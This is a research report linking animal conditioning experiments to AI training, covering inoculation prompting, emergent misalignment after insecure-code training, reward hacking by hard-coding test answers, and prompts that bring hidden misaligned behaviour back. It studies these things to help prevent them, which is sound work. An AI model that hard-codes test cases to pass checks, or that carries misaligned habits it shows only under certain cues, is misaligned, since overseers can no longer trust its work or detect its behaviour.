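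Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, ran the full comparison with an artificial agent. The agent learned to find a reward in the left arm of a simulated maze under white light. Kappel and Cheng then removed the reward and turned the light blue, and the agent gradually stopped preferring the left arm. The preference returned when the light was white again. Agents that had white light throughout showed no such return. A network trained by reinforcement learning can therefore show renewal, but renewal in this agent depended heavily on repeated training on stored memories of all its earlier trials, and GRPO has no such store.

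Qiao found renewal within a single prompt in small models with standard softmax attention, but mostly not in those with error-correcting layers. For changes to a model's weights, the nearest thing to an ABA test is in *Conditional misalignment* by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), who trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. This training also makes the model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, after which harmful answers almost vanished. But harmful answers were about ten times as common when the prompt asked for answers laid out like computer code, as in the first training.

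Even then they made up only 0.41 per cent of answers, and they came from two of the eight test questions. The model had also learned by imitating examples, without any reward. No comparison group received the harmless examples in a coding format, so the experiment cannot show that the change of context between the two rounds of training preserved the behaviour.

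## Inoculation prompting: can an added cue take the credit for bad behaviour?

Dubiński and colleagues found when they retrained GPT-4o that harmless training can leave a bad habit in place. Inoculation prompting is meant to stop the habit from forming. A developer who has to train on flawed examples adds an instruction to produce the flaw, then removes the instruction before anyone uses the model. The model then shows the flaw less than if it had been trained on the same examples without the instruction.

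### Spanish, capital letters and hard-coded tests

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to imitate correct answers to arithmetic problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered general questions in Spanish and capitals too. Tan and colleagues repeated the training with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, which read "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without that prompt, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. After training with a prompt about capitals instead, it almost never used capitals but still answered in Spanish.

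In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. When only the Spanish examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model never answered in Spanish.

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task. They trained a small Qwen model on Python solutions that only returned the value needed to pass the one visible test. In some training runs, they added an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before, even though every training example was a hack.

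*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) used a similar task with three newer models. The table shows the share of hard-coded answers. The inoculated models also trained on some clean examples without the instruction, so the instruction may not account for all of the drop in hard-coding.

| Model | Ordinary training | Inoculated, no instruction at test | Inoculated, instruction at test | Untrained, instruction at test |
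|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% | 31.5% |
| Gemma | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| OLMo | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% | 40.1% |

This is not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the training examples show the wrong behaviour. Two other tasks that Wichers and colleagues used come closer. In one, a model learned to score restaurant reviews, and every review that mentioned ambience was favourable. In the other, users proposed solutions to mathematics problems and were always right, so the model learned to agree with users. The labels were correct in both tasks, but the training was confounded, as it was when the right answer was always option A. However, the model learned by imitating answers rather than from reward.

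Inoculation helped in both tasks. Telling the model to score reviews higher if they mentioned ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the confound. With the agreeable model, small changes in wording had large effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

### An instruction that takes the credit

Doctors have used a similar method with food. Chemotherapy causes nausea, and patients often come to dislike whatever they ate beforehand. The textbook chapter *Cue Competition & Extinction Effects* describes a study from 1980 in which patients ate ice cream as a "scapegoat". They developed an aversion to the ice cream, which made them less likely to develop one to more nutritious foods.

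Inoculation prompting may work in the same way. In the Spanish experiment, the outcome is an answer in Spanish, and the cues are the instruction and the rest of the prompt, such as the question and the chat format, which will still be there when people use the model. The instruction already predicts Spanish, so little prediction error is left to connect Spanish with the rest of the prompt. No cue already predicts the capitals, so the model learns to write in capitals as a general habit.

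The factor 1 − p, which shrinks as a network grows confident of the right output in gradient starvation, also applies here. If a model would answer in Spanish 1 per cent of the time without the instruction and 95 per cent with it, the instruction reduces this factor from 0.99 to 0.05.

Tan and colleagues say that inoculation makes a trait "less surprising", and Wichers and colleagues say that it removes "optimization pressure". The comparison with cue competition is this report's own. Wang, Liu and colleagues apply the Rescorla-Wagner model to language models in *Rescorla-Wagner Steering of LLMs for Undesired Behaviors over Disproportionate Inappropriate Context*, but they use it to study how competing pieces of text in a prompt influence an answer.

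### The residual reward

In June 2026, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, put the idea into a formula. They first measure how much more likely the instruction makes an answer y to a question x:

A = log π₀(y | x, instruction) − log π₀(y | x)

Here π₀ is the model before training. They then treat the training signal as a reward that measures how far the model would have to move. If q is the probability of the answer according to the training signal and β is a scaling constant, the reward without the instruction is

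r = β × log (q / π₀(y | x))

With the instruction in place, the model starts closer to the target, and the residual reward is

r − β × A

leaving out constants that do not affect what the model learns. Suppose that β is 1, every training answer is in Spanish and in capitals, and the untrained model does each of these things 1 per cent of the time. The instruction to speak Spanish raises the first figure to 90 per cent and leaves the second alone.

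| Habit | Reward | A | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.61 | 4.50 | 0.11 |
| Capitals | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |

Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away". Like the Rescorla-Wagner error, λ − V_total, the residual is the outcome minus what the cues already predict. Both can be negative. If only half the training answers were in Spanish, the residual for Spanish would be log(0.5/0.9), or about −0.59, and training should make Spanish less common.

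But the Rescorla-Wagner error shrinks from trial to trial, whereas the residual compares the training signal with the model as it was at the start. The residual corresponds to the error on the first trial in which Kamin's rats met the noise and light together, so it measures how much there is to learn. The Rescorla-Wagner rule also determines how the cues divide the remaining error. The formula for the residual does not determine whether a change learned under the instruction will appear without the instruction, which matters most to a developer.

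Bhalla and colleagues also tried subtracting a score for the unwanted habit directly from the reward, with no instruction. Both methods substantially reduced habits, such as overconfidence, that the researchers had planted in a Llama model, though by different amounts for different habits. This supports the idea that removing the habit from the training signal matters more than the method used to remove it.

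### Why the instruction has to mean something

How well an added cue prevents bad behaviour depends on its meaning, which plain overshadowing does not predict. If a cue took credit merely by being present from the start, a meaningless string in every training example should work about as well as an instruction, provided the model could detect it equally easily. Tan and colleagues tested this on the harmful answers that models give after training on insecure code. An instruction that described the model as malicious prevented most of these answers, and so did one that mentioned errors in its code. A string of symbols did not, and neither did a sentence worded much like the second instruction but with no mention of errors. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much less well.

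Blocking explains this better, because a cue can block another only if it already predicts the outcome. Blocking also implies that instructions which bring out a behaviour more strongly before training should suppress it more afterwards, just as more trials with the noise made Kamin's rats learn less about the light. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests of this.

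The closest match to Kamin's design is a two-stage experiment by Tan and colleagues. They first trained a Qwen model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with one of the two names in every prompt. Bob's name suppressed the learning of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did. Alice's name suppressed the learning of capitals less strongly. These prompts worked only after the first stage, so that stage must have given the names their effect.

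Another explanation comes from a 1966 experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling. Rats drank sweetened water while each lick also set off a light and a noise. Some of the rats then became ill and others received a shock. The ill rats later avoided the sweet taste but not the light and noise, whereas the shocked rats did the reverse. All the cues had accompanied the outcome equally, but the rats linked taste to illness more readily than to shock.

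The review *Classical Conditioning* retells Martin Seligman's anecdote showing the same selectivity in a person. Seligman fell ill after a steak dinner and could no longer stand béarnaise sauce, even after learning that the cause was probably flu. He developed no aversion to the restaurant or the other guests. *Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion* lists this selectivity among the main characteristics of taste aversion, along with learning from a single trial and over long delays.

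A language model might similarly learn to link hard-coded answers to an instruction about tests more easily than to a remark about C#. This differs from blocking, which in the Rescorla-Wagner rule depends on a cue's strength at the start. Sweetness did not predict illness before Garcia and Koelling's experiment, but the rats learned the connection quickly. This result requires a learning rate that depends on the pairing of cue and outcome, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule can't produce it because it gives each cue a single salience.

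There is some evidence for both explanations. In Wichers and colleagues' coding experiment, none of the instructions made the Qwen model hack the tests before training, yet they reduced hacking after training. An instruction that has no effect at first cannot block anything, but the model may have quickly learned to associate it with hacking. In Africa and Holmes's experiment, the instruction produced hard-coding in 32 per cent of Qwen's answers before training and 76 per cent afterwards, so there too the model learned much of the connection during training.

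The results of a harder test support blocking. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on French answers written in a cipher that it could not produce on request. Instructing the model to use the cipher did not prevent it from starting to learn the cipher. The researchers then replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of additional weights already trained to produce the cipher. They froze the adapter, attached it during training and removed it afterwards. This time the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher. The instruction was clear, but it failed because the model could not yet follow it.

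### The fixed-prompt objection

Kamin's blocked rats and comparison rats faced the same change between training and test. In a simple inoculation experiment, only the inoculated model has part of its prompt removed before testing. Animals often respond less when a test differs from training, so some of the apparent benefit of inoculation could come from the change itself.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that any fixed prompt can make everything a model learns conditional on that prompt, including the habits the developer wants to keep. They tested this in seven settings, using irrelevant prompts such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. These prompts strongly suppressed some learned habits in one setting and had a moderate effect in four. One setting was inconclusive. In the remaining one, the paper's version of the Spanish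 experiment, irrelevant prompts made the model show both habits more, and Riché and Warncke could not explain why.

They also replaced the fixed instruction with thousands of rewordings. If only the instruction's meaning mattered, the unwanted habit should have stayed suppressed. The desired habit usually recovered, but in most settings much of the unwanted one did too. The suppression therefore seems to depend a good deal on fixed wording, though varied wording may also make it harder for the model to connect the instruction with the habit.

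The objection weakens the case for blocking without refuting it. Overshadowing roughly predicts that an irrelevant prompt will take some credit for every habit, so an indiscriminate process and a selective one may both be operating. Riché and Warncke themselves think that genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method succeeds. Their results come from single training runs of fairly weak models, so the size of each process's contribution is very uncertain.

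### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

If training ties the bad behaviour to the added instruction, the behaviour should return with the instruction, just as Kamin's rats continued to fear the noise. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen models on harmful advice under a prompt describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant. After training, the smaller model gave misaligned answers to 1.2 per cent of unrelated questions without a prompt and to 48.1 per cent with the training prompt.

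Other prompts can also bring the behaviour back, even some with the opposite meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. Most of the trained models nearly always gave their name as Hitler with the instruction and rarely or never did without it. Some also gave that name when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

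Animals trained to respond to one tone also respond to others, but less as the tones become more different, a pattern psychologists call a generalization gradient. Kwon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the model's internal activity under each test prompt with its average activity during inoculated training. For harmful answers, the rank correlation between this internal similarity and the return of the behaviour was 0.89 in the smaller model, against 0.67 for similarity of the text. When the habit was writing in capitals, internal similarity still predicted its return very well, whereas textual similarity had a slightly negative correlation with it. Predicting which prompts will bring the behaviour back therefore requires knowing how the model represents them.

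### Attempts at repair

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (*Don't Inoculate Everything*, 2026) added clean examples under varied prompts that did not ask for the flaw. In their main version, only 5 per cent of the distinct examples were clean, but these were repeated until they made up a quarter of training. Across six settings, models trained this way showed the flaw less under ordinary prompts than models given standard inoculation, and they kept more of what they were supposed to learn. An animal given equivalent training would learn that the outcome follows the signal and does not occur without it.

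They also replaced some of the flawed answers under the instruction with clean ones. The frequency of the flaw under the instruction then fell roughly in proportion to the share of flawed answers left. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the same result for the pigeons' light under the omission procedure.

Africa and Holmes use a new token that users cannot type. They teach the model what the token means while keeping its other weights frozen, use it as the instruction, and then remove it. After training on reckless sports advice, a Qwen model inoculated in English gave misaligned answers 32 per cent of the time when given the English instruction, compared with only 0.1 per cent for one inoculated with the token. The token failed when the trained behaviour was agreeing with users' mistakes or harassment. On two of the three models, an attacker with access to the weights could also find strange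 prompts that brought back part of the behaviour, so the token hides it without deleting it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly reports that related cues raised misalignment even though none contained the special token.

Training a model on its own answers can also help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. The original instruction still produced misaligned answers about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent after training on another model's answers, but benign and opposite prompts no longer produced them. Qwen3-32B gained little from the same change.

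In reinforcement learning, the instruction also changes which answers the model tries. Riché and colleagues note that it can push the model towards bad strategies, which then earn reward. They also cite work at Anthropic in which inoculation reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 per cent. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview, while another group found that it gives only partial protection against reward hacking itself.

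## Latent learning: what is learned before any reward arrives

Blocking and overshadowing concern how cues share the credit for an outcome, but some learning seems to need no outcome. Rats that wander through a maze without finding food can later run to food there with few mistakes, so they must have learned something about the maze beforehand. If AI systems also learn this way, they could pick up knowledge unrelated to their reward during training, then use it for whatever goal they end up with.

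### Ten days without food

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six T-shaped junctions. One group found food at the end every time and gradually entered fewer blind alleys. Another group found nothing for six days and ate later in their home cages. According to Croake (1973), in *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, these rats entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. Once they found food at the end of the maze, they almost immediately entered as few blind alleys as the rats that had been fed there all along.

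Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a longer maze and three groups. The first group always found food. The second never did, and it improved only a little. The third found no food until day 11, but on day 12 it did as well as the first, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. *Tell me why*, a review of research on memory, adds that the third group later ran faster than the first.

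A single meal could hardly have taught the rats the route. Under Thorndike's Law of Effect, food on day 11 should have strengthened whatever the rats did on the way to it, including their wrong turns. Tolman concluded that they already knew the maze but had lacked a reason to show it. Ormrod (2008) explains that, in Tolman's view, animals can learn without reward, and reward affects whether they use what they have learned.

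Tolman proposed that rats build a "cognitive map", a representation of what leads to what, which they can consult when they want something. Most psychologists of the time thought instead that learning strengthened connections between stimuli and responses. They liked to compare the brain to a telephone switchboard, according to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*.

### Was exploring its own reward?

The main objection is that the unfed rats were being rewarded in other ways. A rat may find it pleasant to get out of a blind alley or to be lifted out of the maze, and Blodgett always lifted the rats out at the end of the correct path.

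Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl tested the first possibility in a copy of Blodgett's maze. Their hungry rats explored it for two days with no food or water in it, and came to avoid the blind alleys anyway. The two psychologists also had an explanation for the sudden improvement, which Philip Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, summarizes. Exploration leaves the rat with a slightly stronger habit of turning the right way. Finding food then raises the rat's drive in the maze, and drive multiplies habit:

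tendency to turn = drive × habit strength

Suppose the habit strengths are 0.3 for the correct turn and 0.2 for the blind alley. With a drive of 1, the two tendencies differ by only 0.1. If food raises the drive to 5, they differ by 0.5, and the rat suddenly makes far fewer errors without having learned anything new about the route.

Other experimenters tried to remove the hidden rewards. Buxton let rats explore a maze with 12 junctions for three nights, putting them in and taking them out at different places so that no spot became associated with release. He then let each hungry rat eat a little in the food box before moving it to the start. The rats that had explored found their way back to the food better than those that had not.

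Tolman and Henry Gleitman used a maze with two end boxes and fed each rat nine times in each. They then moved the boxes to another room, where they fed each rat in one box and shocked it in the other. Two hours later, with the boxes back in place, 22 of the 25 rats turned away from the box where they had been shocked. If the rats had chosen at random, 22 or more would have turned away in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments. Both turns had led to food equally often, so differences in earlier reward cannot explain the result. The rats must have learned which turn led to which box.

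Philip Jensen's own results give less support to the idea of a cognitive map. In his first experiment, which used 21 rats, one group explored the test maze for six hours while the other stayed in a smaller maze. The explorers later made fewer errors on the way to food. This advantage disappeared in two further experiments, one in which the explorers saw only the correct path and another in which the maze had no blind alleys. He concluded that the explorers in the first experiment had mainly learned to avoid blind alleys.

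Croake lists six successful attempts to repeat Blodgett's result and two failures, which he suggests came from using dry food instead of wet mash. After reviewing several designs, he judges that latent learning is real when experimenters control carefully for hidden rewards. Robert Jensen's *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (2006) is more cautious. Jensen reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found that they wrongly presented the experiments as unequivocal proof that learning needs no reinforcement, and a cognitive map as the only explanation.

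One of Tolman's best-known demonstrations of the map has also held up badly. In the 1940s, he and his colleagues trained 56 rats to follow a winding route to food, then blocked it to see whether they would take a direct path they had never used. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), which pools attempts to repeat the experiment, finds that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of such shortcuts. The original rats may have headed for a lamp behind the food, the only light in the room. There is much better evidence that rats learn which places lead to which than that they have anything like a surveyor's map.

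### Making the food unpleasant

An animal that knows what its actions lead to may still act from habit. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a test, known as outcome devaluation, that distinguishes acting on this knowledge from acting from habit. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food, while another kind arrived regardless of pressing. Away from the lever, they made some rats ill after eating the food they had worked for and others ill after eating the free food. They then returned the lever but gave no food. The rats that had become averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

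A later rat study, *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons*, shows how the procedure works. Rats that had pressed a lever for sugar solution could drink it freely for 30 minutes on each of three days. After drinking, half were injected with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and the rest with harmless salt water. The researchers then tested the rats with the lever for ten minutes without delivering any sugar.

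Leaving out the food is essential because a rat that still received the unpleasant food for pressing could learn to stop directly from the bad result. Without the food, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever produces sugar and that sugar is now unpleasant. Devaluation therefore separates the animal's knowledge from its goal, because it changes how much the animal wants the outcome without teaching it anything new about how to get it.

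Rats that keep pressing are acting from habit. They may still know what the lever does, but this knowledge is not controlling the pressing. Goal-directed actions can become habits with enough repetition, according to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less for a flavoured drink after 45 minutes of free access to it than after 45 minutes of free access to another flavour.

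The same animal can show both kinds of control at once. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, making rats averse to their food did not reduce their lever pressing, but they visited the food tray less, so the aversion had worked. When pressing produced food again, averse rats that had received only saline before the test pressed less, so delivering the food could easily have hidden the habit.

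### What a separate map would mean for a wrong goal

One way to make Tolman's idea precise is the successor representation, a method from reinforcement learning that stores predictions about places separately from their value:

V(s) = sum over all places s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

M(s, s′) is how often the learner expects to visit place s′ after being in s, with later visits usually counting for less. R(s′) is the reward at s′, and V(s) is the resulting value of being in s. The learner can work out M by exploring, without any reward.

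Suppose a rat has explored a maze where turning left always leads to the left end box and turning right to the right one. For each turn, M is 1 for the box it leads to and 0 for the other. Both boxes are empty, so both turns have a value of 0. The experimenter then carries the rat to the right box and feeds it there. R for that box rises to 10, which immediately raises the value of turning right to 10, although the rat has never found food by turning right. A learner that stored only the value of each turn would have to turn right and eat before that value could rise. Devaluation works the same way in reverse, since it lowers R and leaves M unchanged.

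The map still depends on how the animal explored, because M records where it tended to go. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) uses this property to model older experiments in which the type of exploration affected how quickly rats later learned about food.

An AI system with such a map could change goals with almost no retraining. If confounded training attached the value to the wrong thing, the system would use the map to pursue the wrong goal just as well. A mouse agent whose R was high for the upper right corner rather than the cheese would reach the corner from new starting points and around new obstacles. The mistake would also be easier to correct, because the designers would only need to change R.

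A system that runs on habit would be less flexible, because it would repeat the actions that training had strengthened. Correcting it would mean retraining those actions. Both systems could satisfy Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which depends only on behaviour. The CoinRun agent looks more like the habit system, since it ran through the wall where its own critic predicted the most reward.

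Quick retraining is therefore not enough to show that a system has a map. The maze agents that learned one goal and then another often recovered their reward quickly after the goal changed, but reward had been strengthening their ability to navigate since training began. A system shows latent learning only if it uses information that made no difference to reward when the system encountered it.

### Objects the agent passed but never had to find

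In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested networks for latent learning and found that they mostly lacked it. In one task, an agent moved through mazes that each contained 20 objects and saw only the five-by-five area around it. Training sent it to 15 of the objects in each maze. It passed the other five many times but was never sent to them in that maze. The test was whether the agent could go to those five when asked.

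One version of the agent learned by reinforcement learning and another learned to imitate the best routes. Both did much worse on the five untrained targets than on the trained ones. They still reached some of the untrained targets, because an agent can come across an object just by searching.

The failure is clearer in tasks where searching does not help. In one, a network learned thousands of codebooks, each of which replaced 40 input symbols with symbols from a larger set. Its training included the full definition of every codebook, but for some codebooks it never practised encoding certain symbols. The trained network could reproduce these definitions, and it could encode the unpractised symbols when the definition was in its input. Without the definition in its input, it almost always failed to encode them.

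Another task involved reversing facts. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" learns to answer who Plato taught, but often not who taught Aristotle. Lampinen and colleagues generated 20,000 such facts about invented entities and trained a network on all of them and on all but 200 of their reversals. Despite ample practice at reversing facts, the network got almost none of the missing 200 right.

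Training required these networks to predict or reconstruct all of their input, so they had not ignored the information. This kind of training encourages storing such information more than an ordinary policy gradient does. Lampinen and colleagues argue that networks store information in a form tied to the training task, so they cannot use it on a sufficiently different task.

The researchers then gave the networks a kind of memory by adding several earlier training episodes to the input before each answer, including at least one that contained the relevant information. The networks then did very well on the codebooks and the reversals. They also reached the untrained objects in the mazes more often, though still much less often than the trained ones. Irrelevant episodes did not help much, so the longer input alone did not explain the benefit.

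The networks also had to learn how to use the retrieved episodes. When the researchers removed training examples that showed a fact and its reversal together, the network with retrieval got only about 12 per cent of the missing reversals right. After the equivalent change to the codebook task, it got about 6 per cent right. The researchers also chose the relevant episode for the network. A real system would have to find it among everything it had seen, which is the hard part of remembering.

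Rats may use a similar division of labour. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus, a brain region important for remembering particular events, serves as the retrieval system. Hippocampal damage has impaired latent learning in some experiments but not in others.

The maze task most resembles experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty passed food and water, and later needed one of them. The results of these experiments were mixed, although Lampinen and colleagues write that such rats would rush to the right place. In one experiment that Croake describes, rats chose correctly when first made hungry or thirsty, but failed the next day when the experimenters switched which of the two they needed. Philip Jensen calls the findings from this type of study highly contradictory.

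Some networks have also shown signs of latent learning. In an earlier experiment that Lampinen and colleagues discuss, a language model learned from separate documents that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent's AI, the model could answer in German. Lampinen and colleagues think that associations between the names may have been enough to produce this result, and note that success rates in such experiments are usually low. In one of their own tasks, networks without retrieval also did fairly well when related facts revealed the answer.

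These results suggest that a network relying on its weights alone will be competent mainly at pursuing goals that training has already taught it to reach. The known cases of goal misgeneralization fit this. In CoinRun, every successful run during training ended at the far right, so reward had directly trained the skill that the agent later used for the wrong goal, and the agent needed no latent learning. An agent that can search a record of earlier episodes could also use details that had no bearing on its reward at the time to pursue a new goal, whether or not its designers intended that goal.

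### Language models rewarded for every answer

In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that language models show latent learning. They trained Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems in two phases. In the first, which they call unrewarded exploration, the models wrote answers that nobody checked and then learned from them. In the second, the models were rewarded for correct answers using ordinary GRPO. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests.

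| Model | Before training | Unrewarded phase only | Rewarded phase only | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

All six models improved during the phase without rewards for correct answers, and all did slightly better with both phases than with those rewards alone. Xiong and colleagues compare this with the rats that found food late and then overtook the others.

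The comparison is limited because "unrewarded" means different things in the two cases. Without any rewards, ordinary GRPO would set every advantage to zero, the equivalent of an empty food box. Xiong and colleagues instead set the advantage of every answer to 1, so each update pushes the model toward repeating whatever it has just written. This is much closer to Skinner's free food than to Blodgett's empty maze. It resembles Skinner's account even more closely than random reward does, because it subtracts no baseline.

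Rewarding everything equally should not favour good answers. As with random reward, the average of ∇ log π is zero, so multiplying it by a constant advantage of 1 still gives zero. But the formula that Xiong and colleagues use also divides each answer's contribution by its length. At the start of each batch, the average update is then

average of (1/length × ∇ log π) = ∇ (average of 1/length)

The right-hand side is the policy gradient for a reward of 1/length, so a 100-token answer is treated as if it earned 0.01 and a 400-token answer as if it earned 0.0025. The supposedly unrewarded phase therefore contains a small reward for brevity, which could help a model that rambles or hits the 3,072-token limit. Comparing answer lengths before and after this phase would show whether that happened.

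Xiong and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the improvement that leaves length out. They prove that the best update under their method gives each token the probability

min((1 + ε) × π_old, τ × π_ref)

where π_old is the token's probability under the model that wrote the answers, π_ref is its probability under a fixed reference model, ε is the clipping limit, and τ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. They then show that the new model is at least as good as the reference, provided that π_old already favours better tokens at least as much as π_ref does.

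This proof does not explain how improvement begins. The reference model in GRPO is normally the model before training, so π_old and π_ref are equal at the first update. The formula then gives τ = 1 and returns the same probabilities, so the new model is "at least as good" only because it is identical. Any actual change must come from something the formula omits, such as the length weighting or chance differences between the answers in each batch.

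The largest improvement was on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.0 to 64.4 per cent without rewards for correct answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas measured 85 per cent for the same model without extra training, which suggests that Xiong and colleagues' prompt or scoring hid much of what it could already do. Qwen2.5 7B started at 91.6 per cent in Xiong and colleagues' tests, close to the 90 per cent that Mehrafarin and Konstas found, and the unrewarded phase changed its score by less than a point. The large gain thus appeared where the starting score was unusually low, which points to a change in how the model presented its answers more than to new mathematical knowledge.

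The advantage of using both phases is also uncertain. Xiong and colleagues report the best average each model reached during training, which favours scores that were high by chance. Both phases used the same settings, including 500 steps, so models that went through both appear to have had twice as much training as those that had only rewards. The largest advantage, 3.1 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B, comes mostly from two small competition tests. Judging by the increments in which those tests' scores change, about four fifths of it comes from three more correct answers on one test and two on the other.

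The language models also differed from the rats in when they improved. Blodgett's unfed rats made about as many errors on the seventh day as on the first, and their learning showed only after food appeared. The models improved during the phase without correct-answer rewards, so their improvement was not latent. They also had much less to discover, because they got no sign that a solution was wrong, such as the wall a rat hits in a blind alley.

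Xiong and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on models that operate computers and phones from screenshots. On one test, the unrewarded phase raised the share of steps for which a 3B Qwen model chose the right type of action, such as clicking or typing, from 38.3 to 67.3 per cent, compared with 54.7 per cent after training with rewards alone. But the share of steps it completed correctly rose only from 27.3 to 31.4 per cent. The unrewarded phase could produce this pattern by strengthening what the model already does, if the model came to choose a common action such as clicking more consistently but got little better at finding where to click. The 7B model, which started out better, gained 2 points on the type of action and lost about 1 on steps completed correctly.

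## Experiments that would test the animal predictions in AI systems

Many of the AI experiments described so far lack a comparison group that an animal experimenter would have included. For example, Xiong and colleagues had no group that explored with every advantage set to zero, and Mishra and colleagues had no group that, from the first step, reasoned before answering. The five designs proposed below are meant to fill such gaps, and published studies have run parts of some of them. In each design, every group starts with copies of the same networks, which is impossible with rats.

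### Proposed test of free reward

The question here is whether accidental reward creates habits or only brings out existing ones. Give a small language model a choice with no right answer, such as picking one of eight invented words. Beforehand, prepare three versions of the model by light training, so that each picks a different favourite about 40 per cent of the time. Then train copies of each version for 500 updates with one of three kinds of reward:

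- Earned reward: one word, not the favourite, earns a reward with probability 0.9, and every other word with probability 0.1.
- Random reward: the copy receives the rewards of a partner in the earned group, in the same order, whatever it picks.
- Constant reward: every pick earns the partner's average reward.

GRPO makes no reward-driven update when all rewards are equal, and Skinner's account has no baseline, so the experiment would run each group both with and without GRPO's baseline. Each combination of group and baseline setting would have 32 runs, with clipping off. Researchers would record which word each reward followed and, at the end of each run, freeze the model and measure the probability of each word.

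If Staddon and Simmelhag are right, nearly all runs from one version should end with that version's original favourite. If Skinner is right, those runs should end with different favourites, each the word that reward followed most often in that run.

Random drift alone can also lead different runs to favour different words, so the experiment needs a way to detect the self-reinforcing habits Skinner described. One test is to identify the most probable word halfway through each run and track its log-odds through the second half. The log-odds should keep rising on average if habits reinforce themselves, and stay level on average if the model is only drifting and stores a separate preference for each word. A real network shares weights between words, so its log-odds may not stay level under drift, and it is useful to compare the results with a simulation of drift from the same starting probabilities.

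If the lead does not grow, that would refute Skinner's account for this learner. It would count against Staddon and Simmelhag if the final favourites matched the original ones no more often than they do in the drift simulation.

Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, showed why the groups need the same amount of reward. Rats shocked in 10 per cent of tone periods, and at no other time, came to fear the tone more than rats shocked in 40 per cent of all periods, with or without the tone. When shocks were equally likely with and without the tone, the rats showed little or no fear of it. The number of pairings and the dependence of one event on another have separate effects, so an experimenter has to hold one constant to measure the effect of the other.

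Schulz (2026) ran part of this design in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*. Pairs of copies of a small Qwen model played a game in which they answered A or B twice. In each pair, one copy usually earned a reward for answering B and then A, a rule both had already learned. Its partner got the same rewards whatever it answered. Over eight pairs, the copies that earned their rewards gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and their partners did so in 634.

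The partners answered A both times in 2,369 plays, but this was not superstition. Starting with B took 0.2 points from every copy, so the partners were avoiding a real penalty. Their second answer carried no penalty, and in nearly three quarters of plays it was still A, which they had learned before the experiment. This is weak evidence for prior disposition, and a reason to leave penalties out of a test of free reward.

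### Proposed test of blocking in mazes

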